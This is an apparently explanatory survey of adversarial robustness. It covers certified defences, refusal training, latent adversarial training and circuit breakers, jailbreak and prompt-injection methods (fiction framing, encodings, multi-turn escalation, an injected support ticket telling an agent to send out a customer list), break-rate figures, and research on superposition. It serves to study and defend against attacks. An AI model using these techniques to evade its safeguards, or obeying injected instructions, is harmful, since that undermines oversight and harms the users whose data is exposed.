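Training against a weak attack can make a network seem more robust than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues cut their network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the permitted changes were large, networks trained on one-step attacks learned the peculiarities of those attacks and had no resistance to the many-step version. Network size also mattered, since small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every image when trained against the many-step attack.

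If the defender could find the true inner maximum and make the loss small there, no permitted change would fool the network on those images. The many-step attack finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. This is good evidence that similar attacks would do no better, but it does not rule out a rare, much worse input. Training also gives no guarantee against changes outside the permitted set S. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than in training.

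### A guarantee for small changes to images

Randomised smoothing replaces this kind of evidence with a proof. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, uses f to label each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

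Suppose f gives the label "dog" to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the next most common label to a share p_B. Then g will still answer "dog" after any change to the image whose length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is called the certified radius. With only two labels, it simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog", then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

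The proof works by finding the most vulnerable classifier. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "dog", a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ has the largest drop in that share after the shift. Even this classifier labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud "dog". For a change of length 0.5, the share is Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, so "dog" keeps its majority. At a length of 0.64, the share falls to one half and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone.

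The method treats f as a black box, so it works for large networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change a single pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each on the 0 to 255 scale. More noise extends the radius but hides more of the picture, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% with the noise used for the radius of 0.5 to 44% with the noise used for the radius of 3. The shares p_A and p_B must be estimated by sampling, so each certificate has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong.

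### Why the guarantee does not carry over to free text

The proof needs inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts and a measure of distance that reflects what people care about, and text has neither. There is no token a hundredth of the way from "safe" to "unsafe". Adding or removing "not" can reverse a sentence, while two requests for the same weapon may have no words in common. A small radius in text would therefore include requests that should get different answers and exclude most of the ways to disguise a harmful one.

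A developer could define S as, say, all replacements of up to three words, and prove that a filter's output is the same for all of them. But an attacker in a chat window can rewrite the whole message, switch languages or spread the request over several turns. The objection that Hendrycks and colleagues raised to research on tiny changes is stronger here, because nobody has found a precise description of all the texts someone could use to ask for something forbidden.

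A language model's outputs also make its behaviour hard to certify. An image classifier is robust if its label stays the same, but a language model can answer a harmful request in countless acceptable and unacceptable ways, so a developer would need an exact test of whether an answer gives dangerous help. In practice, developers usually use another model to judge this, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

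### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Some jailbreaks disguise a request, for instance as fiction or in an unusual encoding. Others begin with harmless questions and approach the forbidden subject over many turns. Attackers can also use a program to search for text that makes a refusal less likely, which is closer to the attacks on images. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. It is more dangerous than a trick that works once, because whoever finds it can share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

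In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the instructions are in content that an agent (a model that acts through tools as well as answering) retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket, a web page or a tool result. For example, a company might ask an agent to summarise its support tickets, and one ticket might contain an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The attacker is not the user, and may never have had an account with the company.

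This is hard to prevent because the user's request and the ticket reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part comes from, but the model still has to learn to treat one part as instructions and the other only as information. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve this, because sending a customer list may be a proper task when the user asks for it. The model's response has to depend on who made the request as well as on its content.

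### Teaching a model to refuse

The usual defence against jailbreaks begins in post-training. Developers collect harmful requests, write or generate refusals, and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable. For a request x and a refusal y, the basic loss is −log P(y | x), the same kind of loss used in ordinary language model training. Developers also add harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much. Many then use reinforcement learning to reward suitable refusals and penalise both dangerous help and needless caution.

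Safety training teaches the model how to respond to requests like those in the training data, but it may not remove the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. An attacker can deliberately create a distribution shift by disguising a request so that the model treats it as an ordinary question. Developers can add known jailbreaks to the data, but searching for new ones in text is slow. The model may also learn the wording of the known attacks rather than what they have in common, a failure similar to that of the networks trained on one-step image attacks.

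### Training on the model's internals

Latent adversarial training avoids much of the search through text by attacking the model's activations. It resembles steering, except that an algorithm looks for the addition to an activation that does the most damage, and training teaches the model to behave well in spite of it. If f stands for the layers up to some point and g for the layers after it, the aim is

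min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues, except that the change δ applies to the activation f(x) instead of the input, and y is a good answer, such as a refusal. Activations are numbers, like pixels, so an algorithm can calculate which small changes to them increase the loss. A single change to the activations might also substitute for many differently worded jailbreaks that have similar effects.

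In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) aimed the inner attack at particular harmful behaviours. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained against text attacks, and the training took far less computing power. The method also helped to remove backdoors when the trainers did not know the trigger. Its weakness is its dependence on ε, the limit on how far the attack can shift the model's activations. Some shifts within that limit may be ones that no text could produce, and training against them wastes effort or harms ordinary performance. A clever prompt may also shift the activations further than ε allows.

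Circuit breakers take a different approach. They interfere with the internal states that lead to a harmful answer, whatever prompt produced them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Zou and colleagues, uses two sets of text, one with harmful answers and one with ordinary conversations. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the activation h for each text, and the model in training supplies the corresponding activation h′. On harmful texts, the loss is

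L₁ = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On ordinary texts, the loss is

L₂ = ‖h − h′‖,

the distance between the two activations. Training minimises a weighted sum of these terms and gradually shifts weight from the first to the second.

Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers and that h = (1, 2) for a harmful text. L₁ is 1 if the model in training still computes (1, 2), but 0 if it computes (2, −1), because the cosine is then 0. In the second case, later layers receive an activation unlike any that used to precede a harmful answer, and the model tends to produce nonsense or stop. For an ordinary text, training discourages the same change because it would raise L₂ to √10, about 3.2.

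In the first tests, circuit breakers cut a Llama-3 model's compliance with attacked requests by about 90%, with little loss of general ability. The activations changed as intended even when the experimenters had supplied a compliant opening for the model's answer. The activation vectors also often grew much longer, so an observer with white-box access could detect that a circuit breaker had been triggered. When Zou and colleagues left examples of refusals out of the ordinary set of training texts, the model became more robust but lost some capabilities. They also compared circuit breakers with a method that monitors the activations for signs of harm without changing them and halts the answer when it finds any, much as a filter outside the model would.

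Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later made a few simple changes to an existing attack and succeeded against circuit breaker models 100% of the time. The attack altered the lists of numbers that the model looks up for its input tokens, and the altered lists need not correspond to real words. The original evaluation had claimed high robustness against this type of attack. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can carry it out, but a customer with black-box access cannot, and Schwinn grants that the result might not transfer to such settings.

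Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested several defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, against people who could hold a conversation with the model. These people succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests in a standard test, while automated single-message attacks had success rates below 10% against the same defences. The earlier automated tests therefore showed little about how the defences would hold up against a patient person who can read each reply and try something else, as users of chat services can.

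### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it faces. The history of image classifiers shows why evaluations need such attacks. Cohen and colleagues list several defences that seemed robust when published but that stronger attacks later broke. Mądry and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers reported 70% accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. A change of just over 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly, so the reported robustness must have come from a weak attack.

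A defence can also disable a particular attack without removing the inputs that fool the model. If it makes the loss nearly flat around an image, an attack that follows the loss gradient will fail, but another method can still find a small change that fools the model. Similarly, a filter that learned the phrasing of last year's jailbreaks can do well on a test made of those jailbreaks. Neither result shows that the model would resist other attacks.

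Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences they examined, including many whose inventors had reported almost no successful attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defenders, who had to commit to a design before the attackers began, but deployed models face the same disadvantage because anyone can study a public service for months.

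Old attacks are still worth trying, because a defence that fails against them needs no further testing. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked without modification.

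Skilled testers can also break stronger safeguards quickly. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Three months after the GPT-5.5 test, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The two findings on Fable 5 are compatible, because a model can resist one team's methods and budget but not another's.

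Some of the improvement is real, and *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated FAR.AI talk, credits it mainly to developers' effort and investment. At the time of the talk, the speaker saw no evidence that models become robust simply by becoming more intelligent, and FAR.AI had still managed to jailbreak every model it had tried to test.

### Break rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan regularly measures how well current models resist attack and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It collects attacks through public contests and uses them in private tests of new models. In November 2026 it reported the chance that a model would give forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons "within one attempt". The last column of the table is calculated from the chemical-weapons rates, assuming that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

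| Model | Chemical | Biological | Tries for an even chance of a chemical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 |

These rates are low compared with those of earlier models, and the differences between models are large enough to matter to an attacker who gives up early. A determined attacker will keep trying, and 100 independent attempts with a 1.4% success rate would have a 76% chance of at least one success.

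Real attempts are not independent, however, and the average does not show how the successes are distributed. Suppose that 14 out of every 1,000 attacks always work on one model and the rest never do, while on another model each attack works 1.4% of the time. Repeating a failed attack can eventually break the second model but not the first, though anyone who learns one of the 14 good attacks can break the first model every time. Both models have a one-attempt break rate of 1.4%, so that rate cannot show whether a model has a universal jailbreak.

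Gray Swan's own contest suggests that attackers' success is very uneven. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke any model. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent just 200 would have less than a 1% chance of failing every time. Some contestants may have left after a few messages, but differences in skill are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

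The type of attack also affects how much repetition helps. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success grows slowly, at a polynomial rate, as an attacker draws more answers to a plain request, but that adding adversarial text to the request can make the growth exponential. A success rate measured on the first try would not show this difference either.

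A break rate also doesn't measure how much harm a break could do. A vague outline and a complete, correct procedure might both count as breaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grades for jailbreaks that resemble the severity scores for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme considers how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to use, so one universal jailbreak could rank above hundreds of isolated failures.

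A low rate is also difficult to credit to training alone, because a closed model may have filters around it and a test through the developer's service measures the whole system. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from a company that compares AI models. The index tests closed models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models without external filters, since a malicious user could leave these out. It also scores how often models answer harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* credits the company's researchers with the original work on circuit breakers.

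Even a sound measurement may not stay accurate for long, because developers can adjust a model or its filters after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Most models' scores changed little between early October and early November 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

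## Whether superposition makes models both hard to read and easy to fool

Superposition might make neurons hard to interpret and also make networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. When features overlap, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and an attacker can make the network detect an absent feature by slightly strengthening others that overlap with it. If this hypothesis is right, progress on one problem should help with the other.

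The evidence supports the hypothesis in networks small enough to draw on paper, but it is mixed in larger ones. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons that had led researchers to take it seriously.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so each activation is a point on a plane, and the network must represent five features. At most two directions on a plane can be at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on problems like this, and one solution arranged the features in a regular pentagon, with neighbouring features 72° apart.

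A later layer can measure a feature in the way a linear probe does, by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the reading for feature 1 is

d₁·(f₁d₁ + … + f₅d₅) = f₁ + f₂(d₁·d₂) + … + f₅(d₁·d₅).

Every term after f₁ is interference from another feature. Each product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for the neighbours (features 2 and 5) and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two. Suppose only the two neighbours are present, each with strength 0.5. The reading is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.31 ≈ 0.31, so feature 1 seems to be present at almost a third of full strength. If the five directions were at right angles, which would take five dimensions, the reading would be zero.

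A network can suppress small errors of this kind by subtracting a constant from each reading and setting negative results to zero. If the constant is 0.2, one neighbour at strength 0.5 has no effect, because it contributes only 0.15. Two such neighbours together contribute about 0.3, which is enough to cause an error. But if each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both neighbours occur together in only 0.25% of them. Representing five features in two dimensions is therefore worth the occasional mistake on ordinary data, but not against an attacker, who can produce the rare combination every time.

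The same arithmetic gives the strength of the best attack. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower the five strengths by amounts whose squares add up to at most ε². To move the reading for feature 1 as far as possible, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with feature 1. The reading then moves by

ε√(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 1.58ε,

compared with ε if the directions were at right angles. An attacker who leaves feature 1 alone and changes only the other four can still move its reading by 1.22ε, which is more than a real change of size ε in feature 1 would do. If d features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor 1.58 becomes √(d/m), or about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

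The pentagon would also make the neurons hard to read. If feature 1 points along the first neuron, the five features contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to that neuron, so a researcher who collected the inputs that activate it would find three features among them. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both activate the first neuron, but they don't interfere because they are at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features, which must overlap but remain recoverable. An attacker can exploit overlapping directions, but not a mere mismatch between features and neurons.

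### Robust and non-robust features

Before anyone connected adversarial inputs with superposition, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that models are vulnerable to these inputs because of features in the data. The paper distinguished robust features, which still predict the right label after a small attack, from non-robust features, which predict it well on ordinary images but which a small attack can reverse. For example, a dog's ears might be a robust feature, and a faint texture common in pictures of dogs might be a non-robust one.

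Their most surprising experiment used images with the wrong labels. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", even though people could still see a dog. A new network trained on such images recognised unaltered cats much better than chance, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns associated with real cats.

Non-robust features also explain why robustness and accuracy can conflict, as Tsipras and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose one strong feature agrees with the correct label 90% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it. There are also 10,000 faint features, each of which leans towards the correct label by 0.03 but has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One faint feature alone is right about 51% of the time.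 Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the lean of 0.03 is now three standard deviations and the average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 reverses their lean, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. To get that robustness, the developer has to give up the 99.9% accuracy that the average achieves when there is no attack. More data would not remove this conflict, because the faint features are the best evidence on ordinary inputs.

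A third finding connected robustness to legibility. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones. In an ordinary network, two pictures that look nothing alike can have almost the same activations. In a robust network, an image reconstructed from the activations resembles the original, and increasing one component of the activations tends to add something recognisable to the picture.

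Superposition could explain all of this. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, with attacks limited to changing an input by a tenth of the average input's length. If robust networks have to give up overlapping directions, they can represent fewer features, which would lower their accuracy and make their neurons easier to read. Superposition could also explain the mislabelled cats, if the alterations activate combinations of real features that overlap with the features for "cat".

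But Tsipras and colleagues' argument does not depend on superposition. A network could give each of the 10,000 faint features its own dimension, with no interference, and the same attack would still work, so superposition cannot be the only possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. How much it contributes in real networks is an empirical question.

### Changing superposition directly in toy models

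To show that superposition causes vulnerability, an experimenter has to change the amount of superposition and see whether vulnerability changes with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, did this with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. Such networks can overlap features more when the features are rarer, so they varied how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in anywhere from all of the inputs to a tenth of them, then attacked the networks with changes a tenth as large as the average input.

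Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks in the style of Elhage and colleagues. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Each feature in such a pair gives the other a negative reading, which the network sets to zero, so the overlap does little harm. Vulnerability therefore depends on the arrangement of the overlaps as well as their number.

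Changing how rare the features are also changes the inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the sparser networks look more robust, and their experiment would therefore understate the effect. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) had more direct controls. Its small networks had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after compressing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The task is simple enough that the experimenters could calculate the right answer for any altered input and work out the best attack from the overlaps alone.

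For an attack that changes the answer from class a to class b, the best alteration is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where E is the matrix that turns an input into an activation, Eᵀ is its transpose, and w_a and w_b are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In words, the attacker changes each piece of evidence according to how much its direction favours b over a, including evidence for classes that have nothing to do with either. A standard attack program that knew nothing of this formula found nearly the same alterations. The cosine between the predicted and actual attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match and random directions scored about 0.

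When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. An attacker could change the network's answer only by adding so much evidence for another class that the new answer was correct. Robustness fell steadily as the experimenters added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed.

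The theory also predicts when an attack made for one network will fool another. When the features in the training data occurred independently, different networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the experimenters made certain features occur together in a regular pattern, the networks all arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because an explanation based only on the number of features would not predict the difference.

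Superposition is therefore sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability in these networks. Stevinson and colleagues note that this does not make it necessary, and that an attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change. Shi and colleagues add that the result with right angles came from giving the network more room for its classes. The result does not show how to remove the overlaps from a network that has more features than dimensions and needs all of them.

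### Mixed results in image classifiers

Researchers don't know the full list of features in a real image classifier, so they cannot measure their overlaps directly. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at the last layer, where the features are the classes. They trained vision transformers (image classifiers with the same basic design as language models) and narrowed the layer just before the output.

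An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for horse and raised its score for ship, as expected from the overlaps between those classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Some of this may occur without a deliberately narrow layer. In a network without one, increasing a standard penalty on large weights reduced the number of effective dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

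The overlaps thus shaped the attacks, but reducing them did not make these networks robust, whereas removing them in the toy models had removed the attacks. The average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 in the narrowest network to 0.12 in the widest, yet Shi and colleagues report that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat. Resistance may have been too low from the start for any difference to show. The earlier layers may also have been the weak point, or the networks may have relied on ordinary non-robust features as well.

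Gorton and Lewis tested whether greater robustness comes with less superposition in real networks. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of several sizes. The more robust the network, the smaller the autoencoder's reconstruction error at a given number of active features. They interpreted a smaller error as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation.

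Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, which would leave less for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also found that a many-step attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features near the end of an ordinary network from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks combine many small interferences, but an autoencoder may also need more features to describe any activation unlike its training data.

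Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, designed a different measure and got a different answer. They fit a sparse autoencoder and calculate the share pᵢ of the total activity that belongs to each feature i. The effective number of features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the network mostly uses one feature. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In toy networks, it correlated at 0.94 with a measure taken directly from the weights.

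If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every case. Bereska and colleagues tested this on classifiers of several sizes and designs, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Adversarial training increased superposition in some cases and reduced it in others. It as much as doubled the effective number of features when a network had to distinguish only two classes, but could cut the number by up to 60% when there were ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

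Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one short of capacity does so by dropping them. Both happened in ResNet-18, where the early layers lost up to half their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

This contradicts the simplest form of the hypothesis, but it does not refute Gorton and Lewis's measurements. Their ResNet18 had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, compared with 10 for Bereska and colleagues' version, so it may have had less capacity to spare. The two measures also track different things. F measures how widely a network spreads its activity over features, and it can rise without the features' directions overlapping more. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so it is more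 reliable for comparing networks than as an absolute number. Bereska and colleagues say they have not established whether superposition affects robustness or robustness affects superposition.

### What adversarial training removes

Even where adversarial training does reduce superposition, the reduction might be a side effect. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training leads a network to abandon its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the same space. If this is right, dropping those features produces both the robustness and the lower superposition, and their correlation doesn't show that either causes the other.

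Elimadi tested the idea in the same kind of toy network that Gorton and Lewis used, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The main experiment had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which Elimadi labelled non-robust in advance. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity. At two of those levels the ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features, so the adversarially trained network cannot have dropped the 70 for lack of capacity.

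The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the perfect match, which makes the result less impressive. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and no weak feature could exceed 0.2. The attack was allowed to be a tenth of the average length of an input. That length depended almost entirely on the strong features, so the limit was about 0.9 or more. An attack could be several times as large as any weak feature, enough to erase one or create a false one, so representing weak features would not help a network trained against such attacks. The experiment also covered only sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, which Elimadi chose because the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features in that range.

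In Ilyas and colleagues' data, by contrast, non-robust features help tell classes apart and don't have to be defined by their size. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy version is an approximation and proposes using sparse autoencoders to look for the same effect in real networks. Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that only some real networks would show the effect, since networks with spare capacity gained features.

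Gorton and Lewis's toy networks give another reason to doubt that superposition alone explains why models are easy to fool. Adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks. In the example Gorton and Lewis examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Yet many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, which fits the dip they saw with opposite pairs.

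### Goodfire's case against superposition

Fourteen months later, Cammarata, a colleague of Gorton and Lewis at Goodfire, challenged the other half of the hypothesis. Cammarata had helped find the example that introduced superposition to the field, in a 2019 study of an image classifier called InceptionV1. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and Cammarata and Chris Olah concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no second published example with the right structure.

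Another famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

Retraining provides stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, which the larger networks divided into particular kinds of car. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should instead combine unrelated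 things.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion about neurons in language models to how they develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

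Other researchers are less convinced that models are legible. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Lewis co-authored, concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Predictions based on its written descriptions were 95% accurate on whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, so the test was fairly easy.

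A model can also be hard to read because many neurons are involved, even if each one is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Superposition does not cause this difficulty, so removing it would not help.

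Cammarata's argument is about neurons. Probes and most other tools read the residual stream, the activations that pass from one layer to the next, and superposition may be common there even if it is rare in neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects this pattern in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, because the residual stream needs compression much more than neurons do and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

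Some overlap between token directions is unavoidable at the end of a language model. Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, and at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles in that space. But this overlap is not in itself evidence that attackers exploit it, and the vision transformers show that attacks can succeed about equally often with much less overlap.

### What one kind of progress would do for the other

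Much recent progress in reading models would not make them more robust, even if superposition were the main cause of both problems. A sparse autoencoder separates overlapping features for the researcher, but the model still computes with the original overlaps. In the pentagon, a researcher could learn all five directions perfectly, and a feature's two neighbours, each at strength 0.5, would still produce a false reading of 0.31 on it. A defender could use such knowledge to predict attacks or build a better detector, but removing the weakness itself would require changing the model.

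Giving up superposition might mean losing abilities or adding neurons, if superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, as Gorton and Lewis suppose. Bereska and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their larger networks became robust while gaining features. But a robust network that gains features isn't necessarily easier to read, so robustness achieved this way might not help interpretability.

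Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that legibility can improve without adversarial training. Networks trained in the ordinary way have almost always been easy to fool, so this one probably is too. Attacking it would take little effort and would test whether superposition causes both problems. If it were as vulnerable as the original, legibility would have improved without robustness in the network where superposition was first described. If it were much more robust, the evidence for a common cause would be stronger than any toy model has provided.

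The link is even weaker for language models. The attacks in these studies make tiny changes to numbers, and the most similar attacks on language models are jailbreaks found by automated search. Interference between features could plausibly explain why those jailbreaks work. It is less likely to explain a jailbreak that presents a forbidden request as fiction, because the model may represent every feature of the request correctly and still misjudge whether to help, as could a model without any superposition.

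A decisive experiment would reduce the overlaps in a large model without changing its features or abilities, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that they had no way to do this in real networks, so they could show only that robustness affected their indirect measure of superposition, not that superposition affected robustness.

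## A jailbreak filter that reuses the model's own activations

Interpretability can help against jailbreaks even if it never makes the model harder to fool, because a developer can leave the weights unchanged and use the model's activations to decide which answers to block. Anthropic took this approach in the second version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from early 2025, checked the text with separate language models and raised the cost of running Claude by almost a quarter, while the second, from January 2026, raises it by about 1%.

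### Training data from written rules

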